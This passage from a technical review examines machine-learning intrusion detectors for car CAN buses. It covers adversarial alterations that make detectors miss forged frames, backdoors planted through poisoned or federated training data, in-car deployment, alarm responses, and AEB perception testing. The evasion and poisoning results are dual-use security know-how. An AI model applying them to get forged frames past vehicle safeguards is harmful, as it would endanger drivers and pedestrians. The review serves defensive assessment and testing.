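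Longari and colleagues conclude that autoencoders resist evasion better, but their averages support this only for one of them, CANdito. It still detected 71% of attacks by white-box attackers, compared with 45% to 49% for the four predictors and 35% for the simple autoencoder. However, its detection rate for replay masquerades fell from 36% to 12%. They also state that no attack using a surrogate model evaded CANdito on the Car-Hacking data, yet in their results its detection rate for forged gear values fell from 100% to 14% in at least one case.

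No detector did better than 36% on unaltered replay masquerades. An attacker who adapts might make no alterations and instead choose an attack that the detector already misses.

### Missed attacks and induced false alarms on ROAD

Hossain and Moriano separately measured how often a detector missed altered malicious frames and how often it raised false alarms on altered harmless ones. They compared a deep neural network with four shallow models: a single decision tree and three ensembles of many trees. All five models classified frames one at a time by their eight data bytes. The alterations could change each byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 5.

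For every model, fewer than 2% of the altered harmless frames caused a false alarm. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 such frames has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm, if the outcomes are independent. Anyone who can send frames can also trigger an alarm with an obvious forgery, so a car that disables AEB after an alarm is vulnerable however well its detector resists subtle alterations.

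Missed attacks rose much more. The table gives the share of malicious frames missed before and after the strongest alteration. The two tests used somewhat different sets of frames, so the comparison is approximate.

| Attack | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 0% → 31% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51% | 2% → 4% |
| Maximum speed on the speedometer | 3% → 45% | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 3% → 50% | 25% → 21% |
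| Reverse light off | 43% → 95% | 44% → over 99% | 43% → over 99% | 43% → 99% | 63% → 86% |
| Reverse light on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |

Hossain and Moriano rate extra trees as the most robust model and describe the deep network as completely failing in some cases. The complete failure was on forged coolant temperatures, but the network had missed all 88 of those frames even before the researchers altered them. On the attacks in the table, the two models perform about equally after the alterations. Extra trees also had the easier test, because the researchers computed the alterations on a deep network and reused them against the tree models. An attack designed for the trees might be more effective.

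The limit of 5 per byte does not guarantee that the attack still has its intended effect, and Hossain and Moriano do not claim that it does. If a signal occupies two bytes, a change of 5 in the upper byte shifts the signal's value by 5 × 256 = 1,280 units. In a frame that controls a light, even a change of 1 could flip the relevant bit.

Both studies found that detectors that score well on recorded attacks can do far worse when those attacks are altered. They differ on how well the alterations transfer between models. In Longari and colleagues' tests, alterations developed on a surrogate model reduced detection only modestly on average. In Hossain and Moriano's, alterations developed against a deep network made all four tree models miss over 90% of the frames in the "reverse light off" attack. These alterations probably transferred so well because the tree models and the deep network had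 the same training data and eight inputs, and none of them considered the surrounding traffic.

Zenden and colleagues' results support this explanation. Alterations they computed on a network that judges single frames impaired three of four detectors but not the fourth, which predicts each frame from earlier ones. Longari and colleagues' predictors were also barely affected by alterations from a single-frame surrogate on ReCAN, but they lost up to 60 points when the attacker computed the alterations on the predictor itself. Testing with only a single-frame surrogate can therefore make a sequence-based detector look much stronger than it is.

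### Defences and the evidence for them

In adversarial training, developers add altered attacks to the training data. Zenden and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the effect of the alterations, though one model raised slightly more false alarms. However, they used the same method and surrogate to produce the alterations for training and testing, so the result shows that a detector can learn to recognise a known kind of alteration. They left attacks on the retrained detectors to future work.

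Adversarial training also needs labelled attacks, so it cannot be applied directly to detectors that learn only from normal traffic. Longari and colleagues warn that the extra false alarms could make a detector unusable in a car.

Another option is to simplify the detector's input, for example by rounding values or dropping less useful signals, but the attacker can then hide changes in whatever the detector ignores. Choosing one set of bytes for the whole bus can also discard important data, as Althunayyan (2025) points out in *Detection of Cyberattacks in In-Vehicle Networks Using a Hierarchical Federated Learning Framework*. In three datasets, bytes that mattered for one identifier were always zero for others.

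Maverick, a prototype from 2025, leaves the original detector unchanged and adds a second check. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, designed it for tree ensembles. Each tree sorts a frame into one of its end points, called leaves, so an ensemble of N trees gives a list of leaves:

OC(x) = ⟨l₁, …, l_N⟩

The idea is that altered frames tend to produce unusual lists, even when the ensemble's final verdict looks normal. An earlier method counted the differences between a new list and every stored list from correctly classified training frames. Maverick instead trains an autoencoder on the stored lists and flags a frame when the autoencoder reconstructs the frame's list poorly.

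This reduced the average time per frame from 6,299 to 74 microseconds on one dataset and from 31,539 to 56 on the other. Frames on a fast CAN bus can arrive every 112 microseconds, so Maverick was fast enough, although it ran on a laptop processor rather than an ECU. Its accuracy in separating altered from unaltered frames was about 100% on the first dataset and 99.9% on the second.

The second figure includes a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. At 1,600 frames a second, that would mean about 1.6 false alarms a second, so the car could not act on a single flag. The more fundamental problem is that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani computed their alterations against a surrogate of the tree ensemble and didn't also try to evade Maverick. Their results are good evidence that the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about the second check, but not against one who does.

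Combining detectors should help if they rely on different information, because one alteration then has to evade all of them. In Althunayyan's two-stage detector, a classifier looks for known attacks and an autoencoder re-examines whatever the classifier accepts. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) proposes another dual design, but evaluates it on recorded attacks such as flooding and forged gear values, which cannot show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. Adding models does not guarantee robustness, since Zenden and colleagues' alterations also impaired an ensemble of five different classifiers that voted on the same input. False alarms also add up if an alarm from either detector is enough to report an attack.

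The most useful addition is probably a set of fixed rules for identifiers, rates and value ranges. An attacker can still stay within the rules by keeping timing normal and values plausible, but this makes it harder to preserve the attack's effect.

Physical-layer checks compare the electrical characteristics of a frame with those of its usual sender. In principle, changing the frame's data does not affect these checks, because the same ECU still transmits it. The checks cannot detect an attacker who has taken over the genuine sender, and researchers dispute whether every ECU has a unique signature. None of the evasion experiments described here included such a check, so an assessor should treat it as unproven until the manufacturer tests it.

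### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also interfere before the detector is finished. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model directly or merges it with a harmful one. Either can create a backdoor, which makes the model err only when the input contains a particular trigger.

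*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports no known poisoning incidents and argues that a model whose overall performance has suffered from poisoning is unlikely to reach production. That argument does not cover backdoors. A backdoored detector can pass every ordinary test, because the test data do not contain the trigger.

The experiments in *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) planted backdoors in detectors for general computer networks. The attacker poisoned only harmless traffic, and poisoning 1% of the training data or less was enough. Grouping training examples by the activity they cause inside the model did not easily reveal the poisoned ones. The 1% figure may not hold for CAN, but manufacturers should at least know where all their training data came from.

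That becomes difficult in federated learning, where many cars train one model together. Each car trains a copy on its own traffic and sends the resulting weights to a server, which typically averages them:

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k are the weights from car k, n_k is the number of its training examples and n is the total for all cars. The raw traffic stays in the car, which protects the driver's privacy but also prevents the manufacturer from inspecting it. If 1,000 cars train on the same number of examples, each car's share, n_k/n, is 0.1%. This small share limits a compromised car's influence only if the server also limits how far one car's weights may differ from the rest.

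Such a limit can also restrict useful updates. A car that spends the winter in the mountains produces unusual weights too, and its data may be what the detector needs to avoid false alarms there. Legitimate differences like this could be hard to tell from poisoning. In Althunayyan's simulations, federated training improved F1 in 16 of 24 scenarios, and Althunayyan suggests that differences between the cars' data may explain the declines in some of the others. A manufacturer therefore can't infer that somebody poisoned a new model just because it performs worse.

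The thesis assumes that all cars share the same make and model, and it does not list compromised cars among its limitations. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025), another federated detector, reports an average accuracy of 98.5% and proposes differential privacy and homomorphic encryption as future ways to improve security and robustness. Both techniques mainly protect contributors' privacy, and encryption that hides each car's weights from the server would make a poisoned contribution harder to find.

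Training a safety-relevant detector centrally, on traffic from known test cars, is easier to defend than federated learning. Customers' cars can still report false alarms, which engineers review before adding the data to the training set. If a manufacturer uses federated learning, it should treat each new shared model as a retrained network and repeat the tests before release.

### A test protocol for an assessor

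An assessor could ask the developers of the example car for the following:

1. **A written attacker model.** It states which bus and ECU the attacker controls, whether the attacker can silence the genuine sender, what they know about the detector, whether they see its verdicts and how many attempts they get. The tests should include a black-box attacker whose surrogate learned from a different car of the same model, and a white-box attacker as the worst case.
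2. **A frozen system.** The team fixes the model, threshold, rules and any extra defence before testing. The white-box attacker knows all of them.
3. **Attacks defined by their effect.** For the example car these include a forged brake request, a masquerade with "no braking" and a false wheel speed. The team decides in advance what counts as success, such as a certain deceleration or a missed emergency stop.
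4. **A matched baseline.** The team tests the same attacks before and after alteration and reports both miss rates. Attacks that the detector already misses stay in the results.
5. **More than one search method and surrogate.** At least one surrogate should use the same kind of input as the detector, including earlier frames if it uses them. The report gives the worst result for each attack as well as the average, and the computing effort. Longari and colleagues stopped each search after 50 steps, so their failures do not prove that no evasion existed.
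6. **A check on real ECUs.** The team sends the evasive frames on a test bench, at the correct times and with valid counters and checksums. The main result is the share of all attempts that both escape the complete detector and achieve the effect.
7. **The cost of the defence.** After any hardening, the team measures false alarms again on normal driving and on genuine emergency stops.
8. **A poisoning test.** The team records the origin of all training data, then contaminates a copy of the data with known amounts, such as 0.1% and 1%, and measures what the retrained detector misses. For federated learning, it simulates compromised cars instead.
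9. **A limited claim.** If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% for that attacker and method. A better method could still succeed, so the team repeats the search after each retraining and when researchers publish a stronger attack.

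## Running an intrusion detector in the vehicle and acting on its alarms

A detector that performs well on recordings, even against altered attacks, still has to keep up with live traffic on a small processor. The car or its manufacturer then has to act on the alarms, most of which may be false.

### Where the detector runs

The gateway is the obvious place for a detector because traffic between the car's networks passes through it. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024), which presents a design for a system that chooses responses to alarms, considers the same location. A central unit can monitor the whole car, but it is a single point of failure. Spreading the work over several gateways or ECUs avoids that, but each unit then needs enough computing power and a way to exchange information with the others.

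The detector's location also determines what it can block. A gateway can drop a frame instead of forwarding it to another bus, but it cannot stop ECUs on the frame's original bus from receiving it. In the example car, the camera's brake requests cross the gateway, so a detector there can block them. On the 2014 Jeep, where the camera and brakes shared a bus, a gateway could only have raised an alarm. Blocking a frame on a shared bus requires a device that destroys it during transmission or a receiver that discards it.

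*SecCAN* builds the detector into the CAN controller, the circuit that receives frames for an ECU. The detector starts as soon as the data bytes are in, while the controller is still checking the end of the frame, and attaches its result before the ECU reads the frame. Other designs run the detector as software on an existing ECU, on a separate computer or on an accelerator beside the ECU's processor, and they start only after the whole frame has arrived.

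A detector can also run in the cloud, where computing power is plentiful. In *Android Head Units vs. in-Vehicle ECUs*, Andreica, Curiac and colleagues measured classification times of at most about 10 microseconds per frame on rented servers, but they put the time to send the data at tens to hundreds of milliseconds or more. This delay is acceptable for analysing attacks but too long for blocking frames.

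### Time and memory on automotive hardware

Many papers call their detectors "real-time" or "lightweight". In *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks*, Ghadi and Mohd (2026) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that these claims often lack enough practical validation. They accept the claims only with evidence such as running times on ECU-like hardware or experiments in a real vehicle.

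The total delay includes the time to collect the input as well as the time to compute a verdict. *Deep Defence on Wheels* gives figures for both of its models on a development board that stands in for a gateway. One model classifies each frame in 0.25 milliseconds. The other needs 0.42 milliseconds for a block of 100 frames, but first it has to wait for the block to fill. At 2,000 frames a second, that takes 50 milliseconds. (The paper gives 1 millisecond for 100 frames at its peak rate of 10,000 a second, but the correct figure is 10.)

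| Step | Time | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| *SecCAN*, one frame | 0.0365 ms | 0.5 mm |
| *Deep Defence on Wheels*, one frame | 0.25 ms | 3.5 mm |
| *Deep Defence on Wheels*, block of 100 frames | about 50 ms, mostly waiting | 0.7 m |
| Choosing a response with *REACT* | about 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Sending data to the cloud | for example 100 ms | 1.4 m |

The single-frame model can process about 4,000 frames a second, which is enough for ordinary traffic but not for a saturated fast bus. In a flooding attack, frames could arrive faster than the model can process them, so a simple frame counter should handle flooding before the traffic reaches the learned model.

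On a bus running at 1 megabit per second, SecCAN takes 36.5 microseconds to produce a result, just under its limit of 37.4. The circuit is also large. It uses 68,888 logic blocks, about 78 times the 887 used by an ordinary CAN controller on the same chip. The paper describes this overhead as limited, at under 30% of the available blocks, but the chip is a big reconfigurable one.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In earlier work, Andreica and colleagues measured both on three automotive microcontrollers. An extra-trees model trained on Dacia Duster traffic with 12 identifiers took up 16.5 kilobytes. Trained on radar traffic with more than 80 identifiers and longer frames, it took up about 2,000 kilobytes and fitted on only one of the chips, where it still classified a frame in 11.5 microseconds. On a 2006 chip running at 50 MHz, one of the other models took 1.6 seconds per frame.

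Power consumption matters because thieves attack parked cars, when the detector has to run on the battery. The single-frame model in *Deep Defence on Wheels* draws about 3.2 watts at its full rate of 4,000 frames a second (0.8 millijoules per frame). Running continuously, it would drain a 600 watt-hour car battery in about eight days. A practical design would sleep until traffic appears on the bus.

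### Results that change on the way into the car

Fitting a model onto a small chip usually means storing its numbers with less precision, which changes its anomaly scores. *Deep Defence on Wheels* therefore reset its thresholds after compressing the block-based model, using only attack-free traffic and choosing the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms. That threshold rose from 68 to 73 for a Hyundai Sonata and from 49 to 52 for a Chevrolet Spark. For one attack on the Sonata, the detection rate fell from 96.8% to 94.2%, so a manufacturer should validate the compressed model that will run in the car.

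The calibration data contained only 150 blocks per car, far too few to establish a low false alarm rate. In the later tests, the detector flagged none of the Sonata's harmless blocks but 27 of the Spark's 1,504 (1.8%). At 2,000 frames a second, that rate would produce about one false alarm every three seconds. These blocks came from recordings that also contained attacks, so the rate in undisturbed driving could be lower.

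Live traffic also causes problems for fixed rules. Andreica and colleagues combined a timing check with a learned model. Offline, several of the learned models flagged about 1% of harmless Duster frames, but the full system flagged 14% when the researchers replayed the traffic on a physical bus. It raised 15,520 false alarms with each of the four models, and the timing check alone raised the same number, so the timing check apparently caused all of them. The researchers blame variations in arrival times when frames compete for the bus.

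Some of those genuine frames probably looked early because they came just after a forged one. If the car blocks frames, a rule that drops any frame that arrives too soon can therefore drop a genuine one. The preference for fixed rules thus depends on setting their tolerances on the car's own hardware while attacks are under way.

### When normal traffic changes

A car's normal traffic changes over its life. A software update can add message identifiers, change the timing of messages or change the meaning of a signal. After a repair, a replacement ECU may run a different software version. A new driver may brake harder or accelerate later, which mainly affects detectors that examine signal values. These examples are inferred from how the network works, not taken from a measured study of drift.

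Updates are the easiest of these changes to handle because the manufacturer knows about them in advance. It can record the new traffic in test cars and release matching detector settings with the update. After a repair, authorised workshops can load the settings for the replacement part. Accessories are harder because a device plugged into the diagnostic socket may add frames just as an attacker's device would. The owner's approval shows only that somebody wanted the accessory, so the detector should accept specific known frames from it, not everything that appears after installation.

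*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to adapt intrusion detectors in general to changing traffic, including retraining the model on recent data, combining old and new models, and updating one model in small steps. Small updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. A detector updated on a month of ordinary driving might no longer recognize an emergency stop, so every retraining set should include recordings of such stops.

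Another method in the list lets a model label new data itself when human labels are scarce. This is risky in intrusion detection, because a model that misses an attack will label it as normal and then train on that label.

Automatic thresholds carry a similar risk. Suppose a car sets its threshold so that one in 1,000 windows exceeds it, based on ten hours of recent traffic. At ten windows a second, 360 of the 360,000 windows can exceed the threshold. If the ten hours include an attack lasting more than 36 seconds, the new threshold will fall among the attack's scores, even if they were all higher than any harmless score. The detector will then miss part of the same attack next time.

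Limiting the size of each threshold adjustment does not prevent a large change over time. A threshold that rises by 5% a week nearly doubles in 14 weeks. The manufacturer should also limit the total change from the approved value and set new thresholds centrally, using traffic from cars it knows have not been compromised. Before releasing a new version, it should rerun the old attack tests as well as the false alarm tests. The new version can first run alongside the old one without its alarms triggering any action.

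*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) investigates measuring each feature of a frame relative to the normal statistics for that frame's identifier. The method is meant to make detectors work across vehicles, but it might also reduce the need for retraining after an update. If only one identifier's timing changed, engineers could measure that identifier's statistics again and keep the rest of the model. This use would need a separate test on drift within one car.

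### What to do with an alarm

The car can respond in ways that range from keeping a record to interfering with its own traffic:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Record it | Storage space | No evidence for a later investigation |
| Report it to the manufacturer's security centre | Data traffic and analysts' time, across the whole fleet | The attack can spread to other cars unnoticed |
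| Warn the driver | Distraction, a needless workshop visit, less trust in later warnings | The driver relies on a function that may not work |
| Limit functions | Loss of AEB or other assistance | A compromised function stays active |
| Block frames | A genuine brake request may not arrive | A forged frame takes effect immediately |

Reporting an attack takes few resources, but help can be slow to arrive. Hamad and colleagues cite a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that responses to highly critical attacks could take days or weeks, and they argue that the car therefore needs to respond by itself. *REACT* lists 33 possible responses and scores each one's benefit (for safety, finances, operation and privacy) and cost (to availability and performance). Each score is 0, 1, 10 or 100, and engineers can weight the scores. One version of the method picks the response with the greatest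 benefit whose cost is below the impact of the attack. The car's speed adds to that impact, and speeds of 75 km/h or more get the highest score.

The method's main weakness is that it treats every alarm as real. Hamad and colleagues assume that the detector is reliable and that its false alarms need no further handling, and they give "no action" the highest cost of any response. In their test with a deceived front camera at 70 km/h, two of the three selection methods switched to a safe mode. After a false alarm, the same response would restrict a car with nothing wrong.

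A simple correction is to multiply the benefit by q, the probability that the alarm is real. The car pays the cost either way, so a response is worthwhile only if

q × b > c

In the earlier illustration of rare attacks, only about 0.1% of alarms were real, so a response's benefit would have to be more than 1,000 times its cost to qualify. With all weights set to 1, *REACT*'s highest possible benefit is 400 and its lowest nonzero cost is 1, so no response with a nonzero cost would qualify. Limiting a function is therefore hard to justify without a much more reliable alarm or independent confirmation.

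*REACT* also varies its weights at random by up to 20% so that attackers can't predict the response. This is a drawback for a safety function, because an assessor has to know what the car will do. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises earlier work for offering only limited, predefined responses. But a short fixed list has an advantage in driver assistance, because engineers can test every response on it.

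### A genuine emergency stop

A detector trained on ordinary driving may block a genuine brake request because its training data contained few or no emergency stops. This risk is inferred from how such detectors learn, not from a reported incident.

Suppose a child steps into the road and the gateway drops the frame carrying the brake request. The next frame arrives 20 milliseconds later with the same request, and the gateway drops it too.

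A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 9 m/s² stops in 10.7 metres, just short of a child 11 metres ahead. If the gateway blocks the braking requests for half a second, the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to brake and reaches the child at about 39 km/h.

The safest design rule is never to block a brake request because of a learned anomaly score alone. The gateway should block a request only if it fails a check that genuine requests pass even in unusual situations, such as verification of a message authentication code. A compromised camera ECU that holds a valid key can still forge requests that pass this verification. The brake ECU can reduce the harm by limiting the speeds at which it accepts brake requests and how long it brakes. Forged requests may still cause some braking, but the car keeps its AEB when the detector raises a false alarm.

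*Deep Defence on Wheels* raises the same concern about an earlier system that destroys suspicious frames on the bus. It warns that false alarms could remove many messages and cause a partial or total loss of critical functions.

Adding staged emergency stops to the training data would reduce false alarms, but the model would also learn to treat sudden brake requests as normal, making forged ones harder to detect. Independent evidence, such as a radar report of an object on a collision course, can help distinguish genuine requests from forged ones. But the gateway should not require radar confirmation unless the automatic emergency braking (AEB) function does, because the camera may correctly detect a pedestrian whom the radar misses.

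If the detector crashes or takes too long, the gateway should forward the brake request without a verdict. An attacker could overload the detector to get forged frames through, but the car would be no worse off than one without a detector. If the gateway stopped forwarding instead, the same overload would disable AEB.

The main test is to repeat staged stops with the detector in each of three modes (off, logging and blocking) and compare the time from the camera's request to the rise in brake pressure. The tests should include wet roads, hard braking by the driver and intervention by the anti-lock system, all of which produce unusual signals. Some stops should take place during a flooding attack, when the genuine request still has to get through.

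Customers' cars can supply some of the roughly 300 clean stops needed to support a 1% limit on blocked requests, if the detector records which frames it would have blocked but lets them all through. If each car makes one automatic emergency stop in ten years, 10,000 cars will produce 300 stops in about four months. Reviewers would need to separate the correct interventions from ghost braking. Blocking should stay off until this evidence has been collected, and should be turned off again after an update that changes the detector or the braking function.

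### How alarms reach the manufacturer

AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) divides the work of collecting alarms among four components. Security sensors, which can be any software that detects suspicious activity, report events to a manager on the same ECU. The manager filters them, then stores them in a protected event memory or sends them to a reporter. The reporter gathers events from several ECUs, typically adds information such as the car's position, and can forward them to a security operations centre. AUTOSAR specifies the manager in detail but leaves the reporter to the manufacturer.

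Filtering is necessary because an event is not proof of an attack. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024) notes that events can occur in normal operation, and that the manager cannot tell by itself whether a system has been compromised. Manufacturers can configure several filters:

- A state filter ignores events in certain operating states, for instance those that are normal only while the car is parked.
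- A sampling filter forwards only some of the events when they are very frequent.
- An aggregation filter combines repeated events and keeps the count. If the detector flags the camera's frame 50 times in a second, the manager can send one event with a count of 50.
- A threshold filter forwards events only if they occur more often than a set number of times within a given period.

The threshold filter could hide the false alarms that matter most in the example car. An emergency stop may produce too few events to pass the filter, so the manufacturer would never learn that its detector flags genuine brake requests as suspicious. AUTOSAR also allows an event type to bypass the filters and keep its context data, such as the suspicious frame, which is the better setting for any alarm about a brake request.

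The same settings can switch off an event type, and the requirements allow them to be changed while the system is running, for example through diagnostic routines. An assessor should check who can change them, because an attacker with that access could stop events from being reported.

Analysts at the security centre can compare data from many cars, which a detector in a single car cannot do. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) describes a centre that collects detector data from a fleet, looks for threats, and plans and carries out the response. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) applies this approach to attacks through a car's diagnostic protocol. Automated rules turn events into alerts, and analysts check the alerts by following a written playbook, investigating manually where necessary. News about threats can add context.

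If thousands of cars raise the same alarm on the day they receive an update, the most likely cause is that the update changed their normal traffic. A compromised update would look similar, so analysts should check the update before raising the detector's threshold. A few alarms from parked cars in one district at night could instead come from thieves using an injection device.

### Learned detectors in production cars

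AUTOSAR's documents define how software reports intrusion events but do not specify how to detect them, so a car with an AUTOSAR intrusion detection system may use fixed rules in every sensor and have no learned detector. Andreica and colleagues suggest that a learned model could act as one more sensor, but their proposal is not evidence that carmakers have installed one.

The deployment studies also did not test production systems. *SecCAN* and *Deep Defence on Wheels* ran on development boards, *REACT* ran on a Raspberry Pi, and Andreica and colleagues replayed recorded traffic on a test bench. These studies show that suitable hardware can run small models fast enough, but they do not report false alarm rates from customers' cars, how many production cars use learned detectors, or whether any of those detectors can block frames.

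An assessor therefore has to get this information from the manufacturer. The most useful data are the number of hours the exact production version of the detector has run in customers' cars, the false alarms it raised in that time, and how it classified every automatic emergency stop.

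## Testing perception from single images to whole-vehicle braking

An intrusion detector can at best let the camera's brake request through unchanged. The perception function determines whether that request is correct. Developers test this function on labelled images and replayed drives, in simulation, on the test track and on public roads, usually in that order. The early tests are cheap and cover many situations, but only the later ones measure whether the car stops, and they cover far fewer situations.

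### Labelled images

Testers compare the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the pedestrians in a set of images. A detection commonly counts as correct if the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Recall is the fraction of labelled pedestrians that the network found, and precision is the fraction of its detections that were pedestrians.

A team can run this test on every new version of the network within hours and split the results by distance, lighting or clothing. The split matters because a network with a good average score can still fail in the dark. Hodge and colleagues make the same criticism of AI validation in general, arguing that precision and recall over a fixed dataset hide local failures and don't show how a model performs in situations unlike those in the data.

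Per-image scores also give all pedestrians equal weight. Someone on the pavement 60 metres away counts as much as someone in the lane 15 metres ahead, though the car needs to brake only for the second. The scores do not cover tracking or braking either. Their main use for the next stage is to identify weak spots, such as people half hidden by parked cars, which the team can then look for in its recorded drives.

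### From missed images to missed pedestrians

Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. AEB gets ten images, which take one second at SMIRK's minimum rate, between the moment the pedestrian comes into view and the last moment at which braking can prevent the collision. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten images is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

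This figure is not credible, because the ten images show the same person in the same coat against a similar background, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. In the extreme case, the network detects 90% of pedestrians in every image and the other 10% in none. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but it misses one pedestrian in ten in all ten images.

Real networks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of encounters are hard and the network misses the pedestrian in 90% of the images from them. For the overall rate to stay at 10%, it must miss about 5.8% of the images from the other encounters. Almost all the risk then comes from the hard encounters:

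0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%, or about 1 in 57

A tracker that requires confirmation raises the risk further. The right-hand column below is for AEB that brakes only after three detections in a row.

| How the misses are spread | No detection in ten images | Never three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 190 |
| Mostly in the hard 5% of encounters | 1 in 57 | 1 in 20 |
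| All in 10% of encounters | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The miss rate per image is 10% in every row, so an assessor cannot use it to determine which row applies. The team has to group its images by encounter and count the encounters in which the software would have requested braking in time. Ten thousand images from 200 encounters then give only 200 observations, and even if AEB would have braked in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate per encounter is about 1.5%.

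False detections cluster, as an intrusion detector's false alarms do. A shadow that looks like a person in one image tends to look like one in the next, so requiring three detections in a row filters out fewer false detections than it would if the errors were independent.

### Replayed drives

In a replay, the team feeds recorded camera and radar data through the complete software in the original order and logs when it would have warned or braked. The replay includes the tracker and the timing, so the team can count encounters instead of images.

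Replay is particularly good at finding unwarranted braking, because ordinary driving includes many situations in which the system could brake by mistake. Replay also makes it easy to compare software versions. If an update would brake at a bridge where the previous version did not, an engineer can watch the recording and see why.

However, a recording doesn't change when the software decides to brake. The recorded car carries on at its old speed, so every later image shows a scene that would not have occurred. Edited recordings of bus traffic have the same flaw. Collisions are also rare in recorded drives, since drivers usually brake well before AEB would have to, so a replay is of little use for judging whether AEB would have stopped the car in time. Recordings suit only the camera setup that made them, so the manufacturer may need to record again if it changes the lens or mounts the camera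 higher.

The encounters in which the software reacted late, or reacted when nothing was there, are good candidates for simulation. The team can change the pedestrian's speed or the light in the simulation and see what happens after the brakes come on.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scene changes when the virtual car brakes. Some simulators give the braking software a ready-made list of objects, which tests its decisions and the car's control but skips perception. Others render images for the neural network to process, which tests the whole chain from perception to braking, provided the network responds to rendered images as it does to real ones.

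Hodge and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. With six parameters and ten values for each, the child example yields a million concrete scenarios, and most of those picked by random sampling are uninteresting.

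Their own method uses a language model to write scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. Another model critiques each scenario, and the simulator runs the revised version. Depending on the result, the framework either generates close variants of an edge case or explores new scenarios. It then groups the results to identify the conditions behind the failures. In their experiments, it found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. The scenarios consisted of obstacles, waypoints and goals for a robot, so the experiments tested the search method, not pedestrian detection in images.

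The share of failures in such a search is not a failure rate for the road. If 50 of 1,000 scenarios end in a collision, that may only reflect how effectively the search finds dangerous scenarios. To estimate a road failure rate, a team has to weight each scenario by how often it occurs in traffic, which requires road data. The unweighted failures are enough for choosing track tests.

### The track tests in FMVSS 127

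Track tests are the first in which a real camera, brakes and tyres have to work together. The American standard FMVSS 127, due to apply from September 2029, requires the car to warn the driver and then avoid any contact. The text in eCFR doesn't set a number of runs or a permitted failure rate, and the tester can choose any speed within each range.

In tests with a stationary vehicle ahead, the car approaches at 10 to 80 km/h and the driver does not brake. Between 70 and 100 km/h, the tester presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to produce 0.4 g, and AEB has to supply the remaining braking. The maximum speeds are the same when the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 km/h. In other tests, both vehicles travel at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres apart, before the one ahead brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g.

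Some pedestrian tests take place in light of no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the level of moonlight. The tester repeats them with the headlights on low and high beam. The table compares the pedestrian tests with those in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which European consumer testers use to rate new cars.

| Pedestrian | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the near side | 10–60 km/h, day and dark | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
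| Adult crossing from the far side at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Child emerging from behind parked vehicles | 10–50 km/h, day | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h, day and dark | – |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h, day and dark | 10–60 km/h for braking, 50–80 km/h for warning, day and night |
| Adult crossing the road the car turns into | – | 10–25 km/h |

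In the child test, AEB may have only a few images to work from. In the American version, the child walks at 5 km/h and the parked vehicles can be as little as 2.2 metres from the car's line of travel, so the child comes into view about 1.6 seconds before the collision would occur. To stop in time from 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking about 0.8 seconds before the collision would occur. That leaves 0.8 seconds, or eight images at ten a second, and the brakes need part of that time to build up pressure.

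In the two false-activation tests, the car drives at 80 km/h in daylight over a steel plate or between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The plate is like those used to cover roadworks and measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. The tester runs each test with and without pressing the brake, and the limit on added braking is 0.25 g in both cases.

All the tests take place on a dry road with clean sensors and no rain, fog or low sun ahead, so a pass doesn't show how the system performs in fog or glare. NHTSA's November proposal to delay the standard would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate from their nominal values, and add procedures for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver to them.

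### How Euro NCAP tests cars

Euro NCAP grades a car's performance rather than requiring it to avoid every collision. Each scenario is a grid of speeds and points of impact, and the manufacturer predicts a colour-coded result for every cell before testing. For example, when a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, avoiding it earns green and full marks. An impact at up to 10 km/h is yellow (75%), up to 20 is orange (50%) and up to 30 is brown (25%). Anything faster is red and scores nothing.

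Some scenarios allow no partial credit. A car that turns across the path of a pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle must avoid the collision completely. Where Euro NCAP assesses only the warning for a pedestrian or cyclist ahead, the warning must come at least 1.7 seconds before the predicted impact.

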